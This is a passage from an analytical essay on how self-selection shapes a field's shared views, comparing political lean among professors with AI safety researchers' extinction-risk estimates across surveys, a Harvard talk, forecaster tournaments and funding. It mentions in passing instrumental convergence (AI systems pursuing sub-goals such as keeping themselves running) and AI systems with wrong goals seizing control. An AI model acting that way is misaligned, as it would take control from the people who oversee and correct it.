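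| Americans changing jobs (Chinoy and Koenen) | Already resembled their future colleagues politically | Small effect on people registered with neither main party, none detected on others | Strong over one to three years, but can't separate workers' choices from employers' |

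## Whether a shared view reflects the evidence or who joined

Members of a profession may also agree because they are right. Almost all doctors believe that smoking causes lung cancer because the evidence shows it does, not because of who applies to medical school. Some liberals explain professors' politics similarly, arguing that professors are more capable or better informed than most people, and that capable and informed people tend to reach liberal conclusions. If so, a university that hired purely on merit would lean left even if academia had no political reputation and its members never influenced one another.

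### Testing the ability explanation

Many studies have found that people who score higher on intelligence tests are more liberal on issues such as abortion, same-sex marriage and free speech, as Noah Carl notes in his doctoral thesis in sociology, *Cognitive Ability and Socio-political Beliefs and Attitudes* (2017). The thesis includes a study, first published in 2015, of how much of professors' liberalism this pattern could explain.

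Carl compared three groups' answers to the same questions. He took the professors from Gross and Simmons's survey and the general public from the GSS for 2000 to 2014. The third group was the 4 percent or so of GSS respondents who got every word right in a ten-word vocabulary test. He puts their average IQ at about 128, in line with published estimates for academics. For each question he then calculated:

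**share ability could explain = (top scorers − public) ÷ (professors − public)**

Professors were 36 percentage points more likely than the public to call themselves liberal, and top scorers were 16 points more likely. Ability could therefore explain 44 percent (16/36) of the gap between professors and the public. The table gives the main results.

| Position | Professors compared with the public (points) | Share ability could explain (%) |
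|---|---|---|
| Calls self liberal | +36 | 44 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | +33 | 66 |
| Homosexual relations are not wrong at all | +31 | 80 |
| Rejects traditional gender roles | +22 | 70 |
| Democrat | +18 | 13 |
| Government should reduce income differences | +17 | 0 |
| Republican | −13 | 11 |
| Calls self conservative | −15 | 23 |

Ability could explain most of the gap between professors and the public on social questions, but little of the gap in party and none of the gap in views on reducing income differences. The last result is tentative because Gross and Simmons reported the answers in three groups without saying how they had formed them, so Carl had to guess. Under his alternative guess, the main difference is that professors are about 21 points less likely than the public to oppose reducing income differences, and ability explains none of that either.

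Carl's percentages also imply about 0.7 liberals per conservative among the public, 1.3 among the top scorers and 3.1 among professors. Ability could multiply this ratio by about 1.8, and everything else would then multiply it by a further 2.3.

Even the factor of 1.8 may be too high, because a vocabulary test measures verbal ability, where liberals do best. Among college seniors in a HERI survey, conservatives scored 14 points lower than liberals on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admissions test, but 9 points higher on the mathematical part. Carl also had no test scores for the professors, so he could show only how much of the gap ability might explain, as he acknowledges.

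Intelligence explains the lean less well in Britain. Carl's *Lackademia*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, reports that about half of the public supports right-wing or conservative parties, compared with less than 12 percent of academics. Yet people in the top 5 percent for IQ divide among the parties in much the same way as everyone else. Carl found some support for a different explanation, that very able people who are also open to new experiences lean left. But this explanation has trouble accounting for the scarcity of libertarians among American professors, since American libertarians score as high as liberals on openness and higher on cognitive ability.

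### Why Gross and Fosse rejected it

Gross and Fosse had already tested the ability explanation. In their decomposition of the GSS data, professors' greater verbal ability "does nothing to account for the political gap" between them and other Americans. Gross later studied which college students wanted to become professors, and found that controlling for SAT scores hardly changed the effect of being liberal. In the Add Health data, controlling for grades and vocabulary reduced that effect only modestly.

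Carl thinks these three analyses understate the role of ability. The professors in the GSS averaged only 8.04 out of 10 on the vocabulary test, which he equates to an IQ of about 115, well below other estimates for academics. All three analyses also placed people on a single scale from liberal to conservative. Several studies have found that more able people are further left on social questions but further right on redistribution and government control of the economy, and a single scale can hide both tendencies. The analyses also controlled for traits such as family background, which may affect ability.

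The results conflict less than they seem to. The Add Health researchers compared college graduates with one another, and graduates have already been selected for ability. Ability could help explain why graduates are more liberal than the public without explaining why some of them seek doctorates. Gross and Fosse compared professors with the whole public, but they also controlled for advanced degrees, which abler people are more likely to earn. They may therefore have attributed some of the effect of ability to degrees.

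In their working paper, which Thorne quotes, Gross and Fosse suggest that American society increasingly selects professors for "a conjunction of perceived academic potential and liberal politics". They drew this from their theory of typecasting, and the GSS data can't confirm it.

Carl argues that typecasting, conformity and discrimination can only amplify a tilt that already exists, so something else must have started it, perhaps ability or personality. A historical accident could also have started it, as Gross believes. But unlike an accident, ability acts on every new generation, so it could help keep the tilt from fading even if young people respond only weakly to academia's reputation.

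Idan Solon gives ability a larger role in *Scholarly Elites Orient Left, Irrespective Of Academic Affiliation* (2015), a reply to an earlier article by Carl. He argues that highly intelligent people are more considerate of minorities and of unorthodox ideas, and denies that discrimination or self-selection explains the liberal majority in academia. In his account, support for the left falls as intelligence rises, then climbs again from about the 80th percentile. He also argues that distinguished scholars lean left whether or not they work at universities. Part of his evidence is that Nobel laureates and Pulitzer Prize winners give far more often to Democrats than to Republicans. However, donations exaggerate political imbalances. Pulitzer winners are also mostly writers and journalists, and writing is among the most Democratic occupations in Chinoy and Koenen's data, so the winners' donations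 don't cleanly separate the effect of ability from that of self-selection.

Even if ability fully explained why professors lean left, that would not show that liberals are right. Anyone who treats the opinions of clever people as evidence for the liberal view on abortion should also treat them as evidence on redistribution, where clever people often take the conservative view. Many political disagreements also depend on values, and greater ability can't settle those. The argument from ability is stronger for factual questions, where knowing more should bring people closer to the truth.

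### What agreement is worth when believers join

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people believe a factual claim, and that 20 percent of the believers join a field that studies it, compared with 1 percent of the others. The field then has 20 believers and 9 sceptics, so 69 percent of its members already believed the claim when they joined.

That percentage would be the same whether the claim was true or false. The original 100 may have had good reasons for their belief, and those reasons still count. But believers make up 69 percent of the field rather than 10 percent only because of who joined.

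Suppose the members then spend some years studying the evidence, which is good but imperfect. If the claim is true, half of the sceptics come to believe it and 10 percent of the believers stop believing it. If it is false, 20 percent of the sceptics come to believe it and 30 percent of the believers stop believing it. The table shows the average result. In its last row, believers who change their minds also leave the field.

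| Believers as a share of the field | Claim true (%) | Claim false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On joining | 69 | 69 |
| Later, if everyone stays | 78 | 54 |
| Later, if former believers leave | 83 | 69 |

An observer who knows that 69 percent of the field believed the claim at the start can learn something from a later rise or fall, but the later figure is much harder to interpret without that starting share. If s is the starting share and everyone stays, the later share is 0.5 + 0.4s when the claim is true and 0.2 + 0.5s when it is false. So if 66 percent of a field believe the claim, it could be true and the field could have started at 40 percent, or it could be false and the field could have started at 92 percent.

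The rates at which people switch don't depend on the starting share. By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is 50/20, or 2.5, for each sceptic who converts and 50/80, or 0.625, for each who holds out. If four of the nine sceptics convert, the combined ratio is 2.5⁴ × 0.625⁵, or about 3.7. An observer who started at 50 percent should now think the claim 79 percent likely to be true.

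That calculation assumes the sceptics made up their minds separately. If one persuasive colleague won over all four, their conversions provide little more evidence than a single one would. The observer also needs to estimate how often people convert to false claims, which is hard to measure.

When people who change their minds leave the field, their departure can hide most of the evidence their switching would provide. In the bottom right cell of the table, six of the 20 believers have given up a false claim and left, yet believers still make up 69 percent of the field, as they did at the start. A survey of current members would miss those six, so a researcher would need a list of everyone who joined to find them.

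Selection also changes the makeup of the group outside the field. Suppose the field attracts 60 percent of the believers instead of 20, and still 1 percent of the others. Only 40 believers remain among the 931 people outside, so their share there falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent. Inside, 60 of the 69 members believe, or 87 percent. A survey would show a large gap between experts and outsiders, and people might attribute it to expertise, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

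When people who hold a view join a field, fewer of them remain outside it. This hardly matters for professors' politics, because too few liberals become professors to change the balance among the public. It matters more when the outsiders come from a small pool of people who have thought about the subject. For example, other philosophers are poor neutral judges of philosophers of religion if many theist philosophers have already specialised in religion. Similarly, when forecasters from outside AI safety disagree with people in the field, they may not be a neutral check, because many of those who shared the field's view may have already joined it.

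### Beliefs and their causes

Philosophers have long debated what people should conclude when they learn why they, or others, hold a belief. Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) opens with a simple case. He believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. So merely pointing out that a belief has a cause is not a criticism of it.

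The phrase in White's title challenges a belief when its cause seems to have nothing to do with whether it is true. For example, someone might tell an atheist that she is an atheist only because atheists raised her. Her upbringing may have led her to that view whether or not God exists. Some philosophers treat reasoning like a measuring instrument. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives no information about a room's temperature, but the room may still be at 20 degrees. Similarly, if the atheist would have held her view whether or not God exists, her holding it is not evidence for or against God's existence.

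Philosophers disagree about how much the atheist should lower her confidence. On one view, she should lower it only as far as she has reason to think she fell short of her own standards of reasoning. If she has weighed the arguments carefully, she can stay as confident as before. This seems right for someone who can check each step of a proof. It is less reassuring on questions that depend on judgement, because a careful theist raised by theists can say the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong.

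How much selection into a profession matters depends on who is judging the profession's shared view. A sociologist's reasons for joining the field don't weaken an argument based on good data about the effects of poverty, and critics still have to find fault with the data. An outsider who can't follow her analysis may rely on how many sociologists agree with her. Selection weakens their agreement as evidence, so the outsider has a reason to look for other evidence, such as predictions that came true or sceptics who changed their minds.

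### Whether one-sidedness harms research

Shared views may also make a field's research worse, by leaving too few members who want to look for its mistakes. Duarte and colleagues (2015) made this argument about social psychology in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*. Five of them, including Haidt, were social psychologists, and one was a sociologist (Haidt, 2015, *It's finally out*). They cite psychologists' own evidence that a variety of viewpoints improves creativity, discovery and problem-solving, and point out that psychology lacks political variety.

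Haidt called the result of his 2011 show of hands "a statistically impossible lack of diversity", according to Inside Higher Ed. Duarte and colleagues concede that some conservatives may have been reluctant to raise their hands in public. The result would be almost impossible if psychology drew its members at random from the public, but no profession does that. So the imbalance alone can't show that the research suffers, which depends on whether political differences help a research team as other differences in viewpoint do.

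Tyson and Oreskes, who dispute the claim that academia has a liberal bias, accept that more political diversity might reduce blind spots. But in a passage quoted in Daily Nous's *"Liberal Bias" in Academia*, they ask what that diversity would consist of, since universities can't simply copy the balance of opinion in American politics. They add that claims need evidence to survive in academia, and that academics have failed when claims last without it. They are right that a discipline needn't mirror the electorate. Duarte and colleagues could reply that evidence eliminates a weak claim only if somebody tests it, and that people seldom test conclusions they like.

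Campbell's *The Trust Is Gone* (2019) develops that reply for political science. He cites theories that prevailing views resist challenge, that people in a small minority fall silent, and that everyone judges unwelcome conclusions more harshly than welcome ones. Reviewers may unknowingly be more generous to a paper they agree with, and one hostile anonymous review can be enough to get a paper rejected. In Inbar and Lammers's survey, 18.6 percent of psychologists admitted at least some inclination to mark a paper down for a conservative perspective. If a journal picks three reviewers at random from such a group, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one has that inclination, though not everyone who has it will act on it.

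Campbell concedes that studies have largely failed to detect harm to research, but he suspects the effects are too subtle to measure easily. He may be right, though a harm that nobody can detect might also be small. The theories he cites give reasons to expect some bias but are little help in estimating its size. His own evidence is mostly personal, including a reviewer who accused him of "making stuff up" although he had already given the editor the public data behind his paper. He expects little or no harm on the many political science topics that favour neither side, such as how presidential elections affect the following midterms.

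Replication, which means repeating a published study with new participants to see whether the result holds, offers a more objective check. If reviewers accept weak studies when they like the conclusions, findings that please liberals should fail to replicate more often than findings that please conservatives. A fair comparison would need politically mixed judges to rate each finding's slant without knowing whether it had replicated. The studies would also need to have similar sample sizes and come from the same branch of the discipline, since some kinds of study replicate less well whatever their politics.

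Equal replication rates would count against the worry about lenient reviewers, but a slanted field could still pass this test. Someone who repeats a study usually repeats its assumptions too. If a questionnaire counts opposition to affirmative action as prejudice, conservatives will look prejudiced every time researchers use it. Replication also can't reveal the studies nobody thought to run. Campbell points out that people who share an outlook have little reason to notice a question none of them has asked.

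The quality of a field's research also affects how much an outsider can learn from its converts. In the example of 1,000 people, sceptics converted 50 percent of the time if the claim was true and 20 percent if it was false, so each conversion multiplied the odds that the claim was true by 2.5. If the field rarely tests its favourite ideas, newcomers will hear mostly supporting evidence, and perhaps 45 percent of sceptics will convert even when the claim is false. Each conversion then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

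## What people believe when they enter AI safety

A survey of AI safety's current members can't show how many already feared AI when they joined, or how many changed their minds afterwards. But researchers have surveyed people with different levels of involvement in the field, including an audience at a public talk, AI researchers in general, and leaders of the AI safety community. Comparing their answers gives a rough idea of how concerned people already are when they join.

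### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early AI safety organisation. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

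Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience before and after the event for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. They could match both answers for 89 people. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median answer rose only one step on the scale, from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

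AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. The audience arrived 34 points above the researchers' mean, and the event added about six more. Some of the 34 points may come from the wording, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and some may come from how much AI had advanced since 2023.

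The table shows how the change varied with how much people said they already knew about the arguments. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate (%) | Lowered estimate (%) | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

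Before the talk, audience members who knew little about the arguments gave much the same estimates as those who knew a lot. The most likely reason is that a talk with that title attracts people who are worried about AI, whether or not they have read much about it.

Kestin and Soares warn that their respondents probably selected themselves and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They also treat the fall among experts as tentative because it comes from only two people. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the matched sample overstates the effect. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The audience differed from the people who join AI safety, since 15 percent were retired and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Although the study is good evidence about who comes to hear the case for danger, it is weak evidence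 about who later takes a job in the field.

### AI researchers as a baseline

Many AI safety researchers trained in machine learning, so it is reasonable to compare them with other AI researchers. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), which reports survey answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered this version of the risk question.

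AI Impacts, the group behind that survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10 percent of recipients replied. The mean estimate of the chance of disaster was 18.3 percent, and the median had doubled to 10 percent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

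The median's doubling from 5 to 10 percent may overstate how much researchers' views changed, since the mean rose by only two points. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent risk estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If many researchers express that uncertainty with a round number, the median can double when only a few of them switch from 5 to 10.

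Some researchers think the survey attracts worried people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer, saying that many took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation and suspects that junior people are more likely to reply. If so, the survey could overstate worry, because *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that in the 2022 round, researchers with no more than five years' experience were more worried than their seniors. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds that at least one survey should ask researchers directly whether they think AI threatens humanity's existence.

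AI researchers are also self-selected. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster may avoid building it, and Kestin and Soares mention career selection as a possible reason for low estimates among AI researchers. The baseline could therefore be too low, though it could also be too high because of who replies.

Few AI researchers have made extinction their main concern. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries to name whatever worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3 percent of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk and another 4 percent concerned alignment and control, while malicious use and misuse each drew 10 or 11 percent. Karanam presents this as a correction to headlines about extinction. It is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher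 can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs, which are more likely and closer. People who join AI safety often do have extinction as their main concern, so they are unusual even among researchers who would give a similar risk estimate.

### Why concern and familiarity go together

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with AI training about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety ideas. Most of the people Field contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. According to the detailed results, 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had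 heard only the name. The abstract instead gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others.

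Field suggests that some experts dismiss the danger because they don't know the research, which would mean that people become worried after learning the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the idea far-fetched may stop before they reach its vocabulary, so either explanation would produce a correlation between knowing the research and being worried.

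Recruitment may also have produced some of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and people in that job learn these terms at work. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for the claim that risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. If those seven were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the average respondent, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17. Field doesn't report that difference, but one of this size is plausible.

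Field's study also included a better test of learning. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level systems. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect and no clear difference between the passages. This counts a little against the learning explanation. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for months of study.

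Other surveys find a similar pattern and also leave cause and effect unclear. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain, Jurković and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40 percent of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Students who had taken a class in AI agreed more often, but the class may have convinced them, or they may have taken it because they were already concerned. In the 2022 AI Impacts data, researchers who had thought more about very advanced AI were more worried about it.

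The audience at Soares's talk is an exception, because the people who knew most were no more worried beforehand than the rest. Self-selection can also explain this. If mainly worried people attend, people who are neither worried nor informed stay at home, and knowledge is no longer linked to worry within the audience.

### The people already in the field

In February 2026, 59 people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a mean of 34 percent and a median of 25 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent. Nobody gave less than 5 percent, the median among AI researchers in 2023.

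| Group | Median (%) | Mean (%) | How people came to be in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 5 | 16.2 | Published at a leading venue and chose to reply |
| AI researchers, 2024 (Portfolio) | 10 | 18.3 | Published at a leading venue and chose to reply |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*) | 25 | 34 | Accepted an invitation and agreed to share their answers |
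| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 (Kestin and Soares) | 40–60 | 50.5 | Came to the talk and answered both surveys |

These figures can be used to estimate how much the field's leaders differ from AI researchers at large. Among the researchers, 26 percent put the risk at 25 percent or more, which is odds of 26 to 74, or 0.35. At least half of the leaders did, so their odds were at least 1.0, or at least 2.8 times as high. By the accounting rule for professors, three steps that each multiply the odds by about 1.4 would be enough to produce a factor of 2.8, such as applying for a first job, getting it and staying. Some of the factor could also come from people who became more worried on the job. The estimate is rough because the leaders' question, unlike the researchers', set a deadline of 2100 and didn't specify AI as the cause.

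The audience at the Harvard talk gave higher estimates than the leaders of the field. If working in AI safety steadily made people more afraid, the leaders would probably have given the higher estimates. But the instruction to assume unimpeded development could explain the difference, so this is only weak evidence against that idea.

The survey's organisers say that the sample "likely skews towards people who have already concluded that these risks warrant dedicated attention". A critic in the comments called the group "heavily selected for belief alignment" and objected that the organisers had told people to read memos by prominent members before polling them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about present harms from AI, but don't expect human-level systems soon, often call themselves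 AI ethicists. They would rarely attend such a meeting, so the label "AI safety" already excludes some people who study the dangers of AI.

People who share a concern about AI risk still disagree about some things. Seventy-three percent of the leaders wanted to devote more resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power, but on average they leaned slightly toward devoting fewer resources to preventing AI systems from seizing it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews in 2023 and 2024, also found more dissent than the interviewer had expected. Seven interviewees accepted to some degree the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. But everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews show disagreement about how a disaster might happen rather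 than whether one could.

AI safety researchers seem to lean left, as professors do. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. About 55 percent called themselves progressive to some extent, four people called themselves conservative, and many chose neither label. That is roughly 17 progressives for each conservative, compared with four or five among professors. With only four conservatives in the sample, though, the ratio could easily be 10 or 40 to one. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all the respondents through LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Young graduates lean left anyway, so the tilt may have nothing to do with beliefs about AI.

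Only about 40 percent of these researchers had been in the field for two years or more, so their answers should be closer to what people believe at entry than answers from an older profession would be. Most didn't expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. The psychologists Inbar and Lammers surveyed made a similar mistake about their colleagues' politics. A newcomer to AI safety who defers to the field's supposed consensus may adopt a view that most members don't hold.

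### Who stays and who leaves

AI safety may lose the people who stop fearing AI, but most of the departures that reach the news have been of people who still fear it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Axios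 reported that Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September, although he said publicly that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better alignment.

A high estimate of AI risk can lead people to join an AI company or to leave one. The choice seems to depend on whether they think they can reduce the danger from inside. Worried people who resign may stay in AI safety, as campaigners or at a non-profit. Their departure then lowers the level of concern inside the company but not in the field.

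These cases can't show how common each kind of departure is. Palisade says it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. A researcher who quietly decides that the danger is small and moves to an ordinary engineering job has little reason to give an interview. Only a study that followed everyone who joined would count such people.

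### Experts and forecasters

The argument over selection is sharpest when AI safety researchers disagree with professional forecasters. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant subjects, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction), gave 0.12 percent, about 170 times less. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between typical experts and typical superforecasters is probably smaller.

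Critics of AI safety say that selection would produce such a gap. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to spend a career on it, so nearly everyone in the field will have a higher estimate, and their agreement is weak evidence that the risk is high. Some critics add that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend on the danger being large. Defenders answer that many of these researchers could earn more elsewhere, and that AI companies have an equally obvious motive to play the danger down. Arguments from motive can be made against both sides, so they don't help much here.

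A better reply is that forecasters have selected themselves too, since those who came to fear AI may have left to work on AI safety. This could happen, but many would have to leave to move the median far. The Institute's 2022 tournament included 89 superforecasters. If 20 others had already left for AI safety, all with estimates above the median, including them would move the median only to the estimate at about the 62nd percentile of the original 89, which is unlikely to raise it from a fraction of one percent to 20 percent.

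Defenders also say that people join because the arguments persuaded them. But the field's agreement is weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments are, because people who heard them and weren't convinced never joined. Limited evidence suggests that the arguments may work best on people who already want to hear them. Newcomers at the Harvard talk, who had chosen to attend, raised their estimates by 12 points after an hour of discussion, while the AI professionals in Field's study hardly changed their views after reading short passages chosen at random. However, an hour of discussion is also much more exposure to the arguments than a short passage.

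Forecasting records haven't settled who is right. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups badly underestimated AI in mathematics. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts came closer, but this is one question, and they included specialists in climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Once its forecasts for 2030 resolve, the Institute hopes to learn whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years also hold distinctive views on extinction (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters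 get right and wrong*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest risk results, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. So the superforecasters who remain in forecasting don't dismiss the dangers of AI in general, though this kind of event is far more limited than extinction.

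The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Two people who agree about how dangerous each pace would be could therefore still differ fivefold, because one expects slow progress and the other expects fast. Evidence about the speed of AI development should narrow this disagreement within a few years. It would not close most of a 170-fold gap, which must also involve different views about whether people could keep control of very capable systems.

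### Signatures from AI company employees

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Many people at these companies took up their work for reasons other than fear of AI, so the letter might show that concern has spread beyond AI safety. It could also help fill a gap in the AI Impacts surveys, which probably include too few researchers from the leading companies because those companies now publish less.

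But people chose whether to sign, and members of safety teams were probably the most willing. The total therefore can't show how widely other staff share their concern. To measure that, we would need to know how many signatories work outside the safety teams, and how many of their colleagues had the chance to sign and didn't. Some worried employees may also not have signed because they feared their employers, so support could be higher than the count suggests. A signature also doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is, since an engineer could support the letter because of cyberattacks and think extinction very unlikely. An anonymous survey of every employee at one company, with results for each department, would be better evidence than a longer list of names.

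## Which findings carry over to AI safety

The research on professors suggests that a job's reputation influences who applies for it, and that a politically lopsided profession can stay that way. It also suggests that gatekeepers treat first inquiries alike whatever the applicant's politics, and that people's politics change little after they join compared with how much they already differed from other people's. Each of these findings depends on something about universities that may not be true of AI safety.

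### Reputation and the route into the field

Most students have some idea of what a professor is like, but few know what an AI safety researcher does. In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to enter the field. Most of the AI professionals Field surveyed didn't know one of the basic ideas in AI safety. A job's reputation can't attract or deter people who have never heard of the job, so typecasting could only have affected people in the small circles that knew about AI safety.

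Machine-learning academics knew about AI safety, but many thought little of it. David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers concerned with existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. That reputation probably deterred some researchers, including some who were worried about AI, and left the field with people who cared enough to join anyway.

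Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. More students may fear AI, but the field's growing jobs and prestige also attract people who want a good career. If career-minded applicants account for much of the growth, newcomers' risk estimates should be moving closer to those of other AI researchers.

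The field also has a political reputation. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the writer argues that the technology industry's right wing has tied AI safety to "woke" identity politics in Washington. She thinks technical safety work has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats a different criticism, Gebru and Torres's argument that the movement's intellectual roots connect to the eugenics tradition. Either criticism might lead someone who fears AI to choose another career.

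In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety field sustains itself. They argue that it grew out of overlapping communities, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. In their account, these communities have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The researchers examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imagined computer science undergraduate who is interested in the ethics of technology and joins a student group to find like-minded people. The student reads about superintelligence there, and only then decides to work on AI risk.

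That student is invented, but many real careers began similarly. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 25 percent of 329 respondents named a university group, without prompting, as one of the four main influences on their careers. Twenty percent named 80,000 Hours, and 11 percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. Bergal works for the funder, which ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. Because the funder chose people who had stayed or looked promising, the survey doesn't measure how many students attended a group and lost interest.

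Typecasting therefore probably carries over, but in a more local form. A student's choice may depend on whether they feel at home in one campus group, rather than on what the public thinks of the profession. To test this, researchers could ask students who are equally worried about AI whether people like them belong in AI safety, then see who applies.

### Founders, funders and newcomers

Gross thinks academia's tilt reproduces itself because liberal professors give the job a reputation that attracts liberal students. Money could have the same effect in AI safety. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the effective altruism community dominates the field and that Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Bergal's team, which tries to get more people working on catastrophic risks, gave away over $150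 million in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a decade of such donations created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

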